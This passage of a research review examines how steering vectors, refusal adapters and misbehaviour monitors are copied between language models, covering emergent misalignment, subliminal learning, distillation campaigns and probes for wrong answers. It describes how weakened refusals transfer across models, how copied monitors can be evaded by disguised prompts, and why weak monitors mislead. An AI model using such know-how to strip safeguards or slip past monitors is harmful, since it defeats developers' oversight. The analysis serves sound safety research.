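| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

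Steering during training only partly suppressed either trait. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, and coherence stayed steady, so the models' other abilities were intact by the usual measures. But steering against hallucination changed how the models handled harmful requests far more than how much they hallucinated.

The hallucination vector may overlap with whatever controls refusals. Steering may also have mostly undone damage from the training data, since Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on hallucination and only 8% after training on sycophancy. Each result comes from a single run, and different safety tests sometimes gave conflicting results. With sycophancy steering, Qwen2.5 14B complied with more of the unsafe prompts in one test (59%, up from 42%) but scored slightly safer on another. Several kinds of test are therefore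 needed to show that copying a trait changes nothing else. A knowledge test alone would also have missed that Command-V's copied adapters made models refuse more harmless prompts.

### Which traits respond to steering

A steering vector that barely works in the donor model isn't worth converting, so it helps to know which kinds of behaviour steering can change. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100.

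| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception, power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth kind, style, were uneven. Steering could produce double spacing, but it often did worse than a prompt on capital letters. Results for misaligned behaviours also varied more than their average suggests. Steering beat prompting by over 60 points on hallucination but did worse on psychopathy. The paper names finetuning as a third method but gives no results for it.

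Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. This fits the results for Command-V, which transferred habits better than facts. However, the same model scored 89.1 on public figures when a prompt named the person, so it already knew enough to imitate them. The problem seems to be that one fixed direction doesn't bring up the many separate facts that a name does.

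The high score for personality traits should also be interpreted cautiously. Across all trials, steering lowered the average relevance of answers to 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and lowered coherence from about 88 to 49.3. An answer can earn a high trait score by sounding neurotic while ignoring the question, whereas a neurotic person would still answer it. The ranking of categories also changed in the paper's sweep over steering strengths, where archetypes and style cues reached the highest scores, while personality and misalignment peaked lower. Public figures came last in both comparisons.

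Whether a trait can be copied depends on the recipient model as well as the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) sorts 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b into three groups. A trait is natural if the model scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains little from it. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points, and an intractable one starts below 70 and hardly moves. Of 19 general traits such as sarcasm and openness, 16 were steerable in Qwen3 and 3 were natural. In gpt-oss-20b only 7 were steerable, while 7 were natural and 4 intractable, and the model would not produce the examples needed for the last one. So a vector for a trait can work well in one model and have little effect in another, either because that model already shows the trait strongly or because it hardly responds to steering.

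All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful, were natural in both models. An experiment could not show that one of these traits had been copied, because the recipient already had it. The categories are coarse, and gpt-oss-20b judged both models' answers, including its own.

Copying a whole personality would require combining several traits, which doesn't always work. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of general traits by adding both traits' vectors to Qwen3. Some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other, with both scores falling by more than 20 points. This never happened when one of the two traits was natural.

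### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of narrow training changing a model's general disposition. Betley and colleagues finetuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws but never mentioned them. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to open questions unrelated to code. Drake and Eberstadt put the rate at about 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for the openly released Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Other narrow data can have the same effect. When Drake and Eberstadt finetuned all the weights of Qwen2.5 32B on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers to the same open questions were misaligned.

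If this disposition lay along one direction, and converters could carry that direction between models, developers could find it in one model and then look for it or subtract it in others. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested that idea on four models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, one each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Ministral 3 and Gemma 2 families.

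Each model received a LoRA adapter trained on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Syed ran the models on 115 prompts with the adapter on and off, and took the difference between the mean hidden states in the final layer at the last prompt token. Syed then measured "code spillover", the number of answers in which a pattern-matching program found code or references to insecure programming. Each model gave 4 such answers without its adapter. With the adapters, Qwen gave 76, Llama 72, Ministral 50 and Gemma 43.

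Spillover is a doubtful measure of misalignment, since a model can answer an ordinary question with harmless code because its training data was all code. Drake and Eberstadt saw this in a model finetuned on secure code, which answered in code 17% of the time and was almost never misaligned. There is some evidence that Syed's measure detects more than this habit. Qwen wrote code in response to all 15 prompts about power-seeking but only 7 of 15 harmless questions.

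Within each model, subtracting the direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers. It also worked on 12 new prompts about topics such as deception and manipulation, where Qwen's count fell from 9 to 3. Adding the direction to the original models had much less effect. Qwen's count rose from 4 to 14, and the other three stayed at 4. So subtracting the direction could suppress the behaviour in a finetuned model, but adding it mostly couldn't create the behaviour, even in the model the direction came from.

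### Three controls and twelve transfers

For every ordered pair of models, Syed fitted a converter by ridge regression on the same 115 prompts and subtracted the converted direction from the finetuned recipient. These transfers could therefore test only whether one model's direction removes code from another model's answers, not whether misalignment itself can be transferred.

Syed tested whether the converted direction's effect was specific by comparing it with three controls of the same length. The first was a random direction. The second was made orthogonal to the converted direction by removing any part that lay along it. With the steering vector (3, 1) from the first example and a random vector (1, 2), the part of (1, 2) that lies along (3, 1) is (1.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (−0.5, 1.5), and doubling that to match the length of (3, 1) gives (−1, 3). The third control was a real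 direction taken from the wrong layer or the wrong donor.

The real direction passed only if every control had less than half its effect. For example, if the real direction removed code from 40 answers, a control that removed code from 20 would make it fail.

The first two controls are nearly the same test, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost orthogonal to any given direction. The third is more informative, since it has the structure of a real finetuning effect but shouldn't have the right content.

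Three of the four within-model directions passed all the controls. Gemma's direction failed against one random direction but passed against three others. In the table of transfers, "Classification" is how often the converted direction correctly separated the recipient's hidden states with the adapter on from those with it off.

| Donor → recipient | Classification | Answers with code, before → after | Controls passed |
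|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | 77% | 79 → 33 | None |
| Gemma → Qwen | 77% | 70 → 27 | Orthogonal only |
| Qwen → Ministral | 72% | 55 → 30 | Wrong layer or donor only |
| Gemma → Llama | 87% | 79 → 56 | None |
| Gemma → Ministral | 90% | 55 → 35 | None |
| Ministral → Llama | 92% | 82 → 69 | None |
| Ministral → Qwen | 85% | 72 → 71 | No effect to test |
| Llama → Qwen | 75% | 70 → 70 | No effect to test |
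| Llama → Ministral | 80% | 55 → 55 | No effect to test |
| Llama → Gemma | 93% | 49 → 49 | No effect to test |
| Ministral → Gemma | 90% | 50 → 50 | No effect to test |
| Qwen → Gemma | 23% | 49 → 49 | No effect to test |

Six transfers substantially reduced the number of answers with code, but none of them passed all three controls. Without the controls, the fall from 79 to 33 would have looked like a striking success. But the paper reports only whether each control was passed, so a random direction with 55% of the real effect counts the same as one with all of it. Some of the converted directions may have had a specific effect that was too small to pass.

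How well a direction classified hidden states was almost unrelated to whether it changed behaviour. Llama's direction classified Gemma's states correctly 93% of the time but changed no answers. That figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 8% to 97%, but Ministral's direction was right 85% of the time in Qwen, with an interval from 67% to 87%, and changed only one answer. Excluding the 23% result, the directions that changed nothing classified slightly better on average (85%) than those that changed behaviour (83%). A converted direction may therefore help detect a finetuned model even if it can't correct it.

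Even the classification may not reflect misalignment, because it separates a model with an adapter from the same model without one, and any training should leave some difference. To address this, Syed used another control, an adapter trained on secure code. Its direction classified at exactly 50%, with an effect size of zero. But Drake and Eberstadt found that secure-code adapters shifted a model's hidden states considerably, so an effect of exactly zero is surprising and could come from a fault in the test.

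Syed describes Gemma and Qwen as good donors and Llama as a poor one, but a simpler explanation may be that their directions differ in length. Gemma had by far the largest finetuning effect and affected three recipients, followed by Qwen with two, Ministral with one and Llama with none. A longer push disturbs the recipient more whatever its direction, which would also explain why random pushes of the same length often did well. Repeating the test with every converted direction scaled to the same length would show whether length explains the difference.

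Other attempts to copy between model families have gone better. Huang and colleagues' converted vectors usually shifted multiple-choice answers the intended way, though they affected written answers less reliably. Disrupting a model in a general way could easily stop it writing code, but would be unlikely to favour the intended answer so consistently. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to move a sycophancy direction between Llama and Qwen, although Syed notes that they did not test random or orthogonal directions.

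### What the misaligned direction represents

Drake and Eberstadt call the direction behind emergent misalignment a persona, because it seems to be a character that the model could already portray. In Qwen2.5 32B, they could read the direction from the model's states before any post-training. Their classifier scored 0.89, where chance is 0.5.

On their account, finetuning sometimes uses this character as a shortcut. A small adapter has too little capacity to learn to write insecure code as a separate skill, so it strengthens a persona that would write such code anyway. Full finetuning updates all the weights, which leaves room for a separate skill. Consistent with this, LoRA training on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers and moved the hidden states towards the persona, while full finetuning on the same data produced 0.3% and moved them away. Bad medical advice fits this explanation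 less well, since it caused widespread misalignment under full finetuning too. They suggest that the natural solution for that data already lies close to the persona.

There isn't one universal misaligned persona. Four kinds of harmful training data produced mostly different directions, even after correcting for the fact that hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs had 0.03 to 0.12. Repeated training runs on the same insecure code gave 0.75 to 0.84, so noise can't explain the gap. Removing the medical model's own direction in a band of layers cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but removing the insecure-code direction did not help. If a direction doesn't carry over from one kind of misalignment to another within a single model, it can't be expected to do so after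 a converter maps it to another model.

The main copying experiment moved the persona direction between checkpoints that share only their pre-training, so it needed no converter. Across three training runs, 2.83% of the recipients' answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. A fourth run produced too few misaligned answers to compute a direction. In one of the larger tests, the recipient had been finetuned on secure code. When it was given the persona direction, 67 of its 2,000 answers were misaligned, compared with 1 when it was given a random direction and 3 when it was given none.

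This comes closer than Syed's transfers to moving a disposition. The misaligned answers were all in prose and were spread over all eight test questions, none of which mentioned code. They were also about as frequent as the finetuned models' own, but that means little because the researchers chose the strength of the push. The other abilities did suffer. The published rates imply that only about 72% of answers in one large test and 64% in the other were coherent. The paper also contradicts itself by saying that the base model can't express the persona coherently but reporting one of its two largest effects in that model.

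Subtracting the persona direction from a model's activations during training can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while finetuning a 7B model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, while subtracting random directions left the rate at or below 24%. This result is expected from the reasoning behind preventative steering, because training adjusts the weights to make up for whatever the researchers subtract.

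### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated training data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then finetuned a student on 10,000 number-only outputs and asked it for its favourite animal. When the teacher's animal was the wolf, a Qwen2.5 7B student trained with a LoRA adapter of rank 32 mentioned a wolf in 50.4% of its answers. The figure was 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256, and full finetuning did not produce the effect.

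Cloud and colleagues found that the trait did not pass between models built on different base models. The reason is easiest to see in a single small training step. Let the student start with weights θ and let the teacher have weights θ + δ, where the small change δ gives it the trait. On any prompt, the two models' outputs differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. A step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with δ is

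η‖Jδ‖²,

which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any prompt, even a list of numbers, never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's and usually moves them closer.

For example, suppose a model has two weights whose sum affects the numbers it writes, and its fondness for cats increases with the first weight. A teacher with δ = (2, 0) writes slightly different numbers. With η = 0.1, one step of imitation changes the student's weights by (0.2, 0.2), so the student becomes a little fonder of cats. In a differently trained student, fondness for cats might depend on a third weight that doesn't affect the numbers, in which case the same data would not change that fondness.

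The argument holds exactly only for small changes and for a teacher whose trait is in its weights, but Nief and colleagues gave their teacher the trait through a prompt. Starting the teacher and student from the same model isn't enough to produce the effect, since full finetuning removed it and Llama 3.1 never showed it. The acquired preference is also too fragile to count as a disposition. The student from the wolf experiment mentioned wolves in only 12.9% to 19.9% of answers when it had no system prompt or a different one from the one in its training.

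A student trained on a teacher's numbers can acquire the teacher's trait only if its weights happen to link the numbers to the trait as the teacher's do, because nothing in the numbers describes it. A converter between activations doesn't depend on this coincidence. It is fitted to the recipient's own hidden states and carries an explicit direction, so in principle it can work between models with no common ancestor. Fitting a converter on neutral prompts doesn't give the recipient the donor's traits, because the recipient isn't trained. So far, though, the most convincing transfers of dispositions, from early to finished OLMo 3 and between versions of Qwen2.5, have been between related models and needed no converter.

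Nief and colleagues also copied a subliminal preference through activations. They ran a trained model and an untrained copy with different system prompts, and pasted the outputs of the trained model's early feed-forward steps into the copy. The preference appeared when they pasted at many earlier token positions, but not when they pasted only at the last token before the answer. They infer that attention has to process the signal first. Command-V edits only that last token, so methods like it could miss a trait that the recipient has to pick up from earlier in the prompt.

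## What copying means for the safety of models

Whether copying through activations makes models safer depends partly on who can do it. Command-V, UNLOCK and VERS read or edit the recipient's hidden states every time the recipient runs. Theseus needs hidden states only while fitting its maps, but then has to change the recipient's weights. A stored activation profile can replace the donor if someone has already made the steering vector or adapter.

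### Who can copy what

A developer working with its own models has everything these methods need. It can build a safeguard on a small model and try it on a larger one, or copy it from an old model to its successor even if the architecture has changed. Sudakov and colleagues note that only the provider of a closed model can apply MATCHA to it.

People who download an open-weight model can do the same on their own computers. They can also undo it by deleting the copied adapter, a separate module, which restores the original model. A copied safeguard therefore protects a service only as long as the operator keeps the module running.

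A donor model can stay private while its behaviour is copied. Wang and colleagues point out that, with stored profiles, a small device could use an 8B model's adapter on a 3B model without downloading the 8B model. A company could also multiply the converters and the adapter together and publish only the resulting adapter for the 3B model. That would let it share a refusal safeguard without releasing its model's weights or its collection of dangerous training prompts.

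An outsider who can only exchange text with a closed model is left with distillation from its outputs.

### Copying from outputs

Several developers say that this is already happening on a large scale. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In a February 2026 memo to a US House of Representatives committee, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from US models automatically, and that accounts linked to them used third-party routers to hide where requests came from (quoted in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). Mahmood said in written testimony to the same committee that Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

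The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of extracting capabilities from its model Claude. It attributes about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, and says the three together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts rather than single suspicious prompts. The main targets were coding, tool use and reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

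Outsiders can't check the request records behind these attributions, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. It calls distillation itself a widely used and legitimate way for companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

Command-V used only 1,030 profiling prompts, far fewer than these campaigns used. This is partly because Command-V transfers one narrow behaviour while the campaigns sought broad abilities, and partly because a hidden state provides much more information than a line of text.

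Anthropic predicts that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, although it doesn't report testing any of them. The prediction is plausible because answers to coding problems contain no refusals for a student to imitate, and subliminal learning seems to need a shared base model. But whoever trains the student can add refusals later. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, goes further in a memo described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He claims that distillation lets the builders of these models strip out security protocols on purpose.

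Toner (2026) told the US Senate that companies have had mixed success in monitoring for misuse, and that they have to balance preventing it against keeping their products easy to access. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers.

### Building a safeguard once

Copying could benefit safety by saving developers time and money. A probe or steering vector works only in the model it was made for, so developers have to rebuild these tools for each new release. Copying a refusal adapter takes seconds rather than hours, and a small developer that couldn't afford to collect thousands of disguised harmful prompts could start from somebody else's adapter.

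Wang and colleagues also suggest training a behaviour in a language with plenty of data, such as English, and copying it into a model for a language with little, such as Swahili. Their example is instruction following, but the method would also suit refusals, since good safety data is scarce in most languages too. They have not tested it. They also propose pasting several small specialist adapters into one model. Anyone combining safeguards this way would need to check that the adapters don't interfere with one another, as some pairs of personality vectors do.

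The number of maps can grow quickly as models are added. MATCHA needed 42 maps for seven models, and Sudakov and colleagues searched up to 72 combinations of settings for each map. A developer could instead keep all its monitors on one donor model and fit a map to it from each of the others, which would take six maps for seven models. Applying a map takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so it adds little running time.

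Models that share a safeguard also share its weaknesses. If every model relies on the same donor's monitor, a prompt that gets past it in one model may well get past it in the others.

### A transferred probe for wrong answers

The best evidence on copied monitors comes from MATCHA's hallucination test. Sudakov and colleagues had models answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and marked each answer right or wrong against the reference answers. They trained a linear probe on each layer of the donor to predict which answers were wrong, and kept the layer that did best on separate validation questions. To monitor the recipient, they converted its hidden states into the donor's space and applied the donor's probe there.

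They scored the probes by AUC, which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A probe that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. The table groups the pairs by number of layers, as before.

| Map | Equal depth | Probe from a shallower model | Probe from a deeper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
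| Relative depth with MATCHA's feature map | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Layers matched from the last one backwards | 0.647 | 0.634 | – |
| Optimal transport | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
| Command-V's converters | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Layers weighted by similarity | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |

MATCHA has the best average in every column, but its lead of 0.004 in the middle column is smaller than the variation between training runs. In a comparison that included several variants of MATCHA, it was the best map for only 9 of the 42 pairs, while a version without the small nonlinear network was best for 11.

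Scores vary widely between pairs of models, which the averages don't show. When monitoring Llama 3.2 3B, the variant with a fixed layer map scored 0.771 with a probe from Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.575, barely better than guessing, with one from Gemma 2 2B.

The published comparison doesn't include a probe trained on the recipient's own hidden states, so readers can't tell how much of the weakness comes from the conversion. One appendix table is labelled "transfer-free ceiling", but its scores are for converted states. If a native probe scored 0.72, a copied one at 0.69 would have lost little. If the native probe scored 0.85, the copied one would have lost nearly half of the advantage over chance.

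Part of the loss comes from choosing the wrong layer. Sudakov and colleagues also chose which of the donor's probes to use based on performance on the converted states, again by validation score. For Qwen2.5 3B with probes from Qwen2.5 1.5B, this raised the relative-depth map's score from 0.651 to 0.745. But this method requires answers already marked right or wrong, which a developer could use to train a native probe instead.

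A copied probe may also be less useful than it appears, because the donor's probe could have learned mainly to recognise hard questions. Such a probe would transfer fairly well, since models tend to find the same questions hard, but it would miss errors that only the recipient makes. Testing the copied probe only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong would show whether it detects more than difficulty.

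### When a weak monitor misleads

How much error is acceptable in a monitor depends on how common the problem is and what people do with its warnings. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the developer sets the alarm to flag 10% of the right answers. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the results are roughly as follows.

| AUC | Wrong answers flagged (of 200) | Right answers flagged (of 800) | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
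|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 36 | 80 | 19% |
| 0.69 | 56 | 80 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 170 | 80 | 4% |

A monitor with an AUC of 0.69, about MATCHA's best average, is useful for deciding which answers to review first. A person who reads the 136 answers it flags finds 56 errors, compared with about 27 in a random sample of the same size. But the monitor is nearly useless as a guarantee that unflagged answers are correct. One in six of them is still wrong, which is hardly better than with no monitor, and users may check less carefully because they expect the monitor to catch errors.

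Rare problems are even harder to monitor for. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are bad, the same setting flags 99 good ones. A monitor with an AUC of 0.69 catches about 3 of the 10 bad answers, so about 97% of its alarms are false. With an AUC of 0.95, it catches 8 or 9, and about 92% of its alarms are still false. Serious failures such as deliberate deception are presumably much rarer than wrong trivia answers, so a monitor for them would need a false-alarm rate far below 10%.

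There is therefore no single acceptable error rate. A reasonable rule is that a copied monitor misleads when people drop a check that would have caught more problems than the monitor does.

AUC also doesn't show what score should trigger an alarm, because it depends only on how the probe ranks answers. If the conversion lowers every score by 2, AUC stays the same, but an alarm set at 1.5 on the donor would almost never go off on the recipient. The developer can correct this by running the copied probe on ordinary answers from the recipient and choosing the alarm level that flags an acceptable share of them.

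### Weakened and strengthened refusals

Wang and colleagues found that weakened refusals also transfer, often across model families, and they warn that Command-V could make it easier to use open-weight models for harmful requests. They add that it currently creates no vulnerability beyond what models and prompts that anyone can download already allow. Sudakov and colleagues also call their method dual-use, and recommend safety evaluations and access controls.

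If weakened refusals transfer better than strengthened ones, these methods would help attackers more than defenders. The evidence for such a difference is limited. In the discussion section of their preprint, Wang and colleagues report that strengthened refusals transfer less well between dissimilar architectures, but they give no numbers for this. All their figures for strengthened refusals come from two Llama models, with one copy in each direction. They tested weakened refusals on many more models, so they had more chances to find a pair that worked.

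The two experiments also used different prompts, and the donors' adapters may not have been equally strong. A fair test would copy both kinds of adapter between the same pairs of models, use the same prompts, and measure what fraction of each adapter's effect remains after copying.

A good safeguard has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the copied refusal adapters seem to have lost some of the information they needed to do so. A change that doesn't have to make this distinction may therefore lose less in conversion.

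Attackers would have an advantage even if both kinds of change transferred equally well. An attacker can try many pairs of models, keep whichever works and ignore the occasional garbled answer. A developer usually has one model to protect, and the safeguard has to work on nearly every harmful request without making the model's other answers worse.

The asymmetry matters mostly for open-weight models, because outsiders can't edit the hidden states of closed ones. Developers who release open-weight models should assume that users can weaken the safeguards and that doing so may become easier.

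### Checking a copied safeguard

A developer should first measure how often the safeguard interferes with harmless requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones. If refusals rose from 1% to 2%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would refuse 10,000 more of them daily. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a developer would need about 2,300 separate prompts for each version of the model. Wang and colleagues used 221. Running both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because only the prompts on which they differ carry information.

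The developer should separately test abilities unrelated to the safeguard. These tests should include long conversations and check for the format and language failures seen with copied reasoning adapters. The developer should also compare the safeguard with a control direction of the same length.

The third check is whether the safeguard holds up against people trying to get past it. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on disguised prompts from an existing dataset, so the prompts' writers couldn't adapt to the safeguard. Conversion also creates a weakness that the donor's safeguard doesn't have, because Command-V's converter ignores every direction missing from the profile. If a disguised request differs from an ordinary one mainly along those directions, the copied adapter can't distinguish the two, even if the donor's adapter would have detected the disguised request in its own model. It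 is unclear how often this happens with real prompts. Adding disguised harmful prompts to the profile could let the converter learn the relevant directions.

An update to the recipient can break a safeguard that passed all these checks, because further training changes the hidden states and the converter was built for the old ones. Steering vectors seem to survive much of this change, since vectors from very early checkpoints of OLMo 3 still worked in the finished model. A copied adapter is probably more fragile, because it also has to measure the hidden state correctly. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sudakov and colleagues tested a converter after updating one of the models.

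Refitting the converters after each update takes little effort, but repeating the behavioural tests takes much more. A developer who skips the tests avoids most of the work of building a safeguard but no longer knows whether it works. Changes that seem minor, such as storing the weights with fewer bits or rewriting the system prompt, could also affect the safeguard, so they warrant at least a short version of these tests.

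### From 8 billion parameters to frontier systems

The models in the Command-V and MATCHA experiments have between about 1 and 8 billion parameters. VERS used models with up to 235 billion, but it copied only within one model family, and it copied a habit of skipping checks rather than a safeguard. These experiments don't show whether a copied refusal adapter or monitor would work in a frontier system.

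Larger models could be easier or harder to copy behaviour into. Command-V's smaller recipients were more likely to collapse, which suggests that size helps. But larger models usually have hidden states with more dimensions, so the same number of prompts covers a smaller share of them.

Many frontier systems also act as agents, which carry out long tasks by calling other programs and reading the results. The harmful part of a task may become clear only after dozens of steps, so Command-V would have to repeat its edit after each new result, on hidden states unlike those for the short prompts in LIMA. A monitor's inputs would change in the same way, and it would have to detect harmful plans rather than wrong answers to trivia questions.

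Outside researchers can study part of this with the largest open-weight models. Tests on a closed frontier model depend on its developer, and only the developer could use a copied safeguard in that model.
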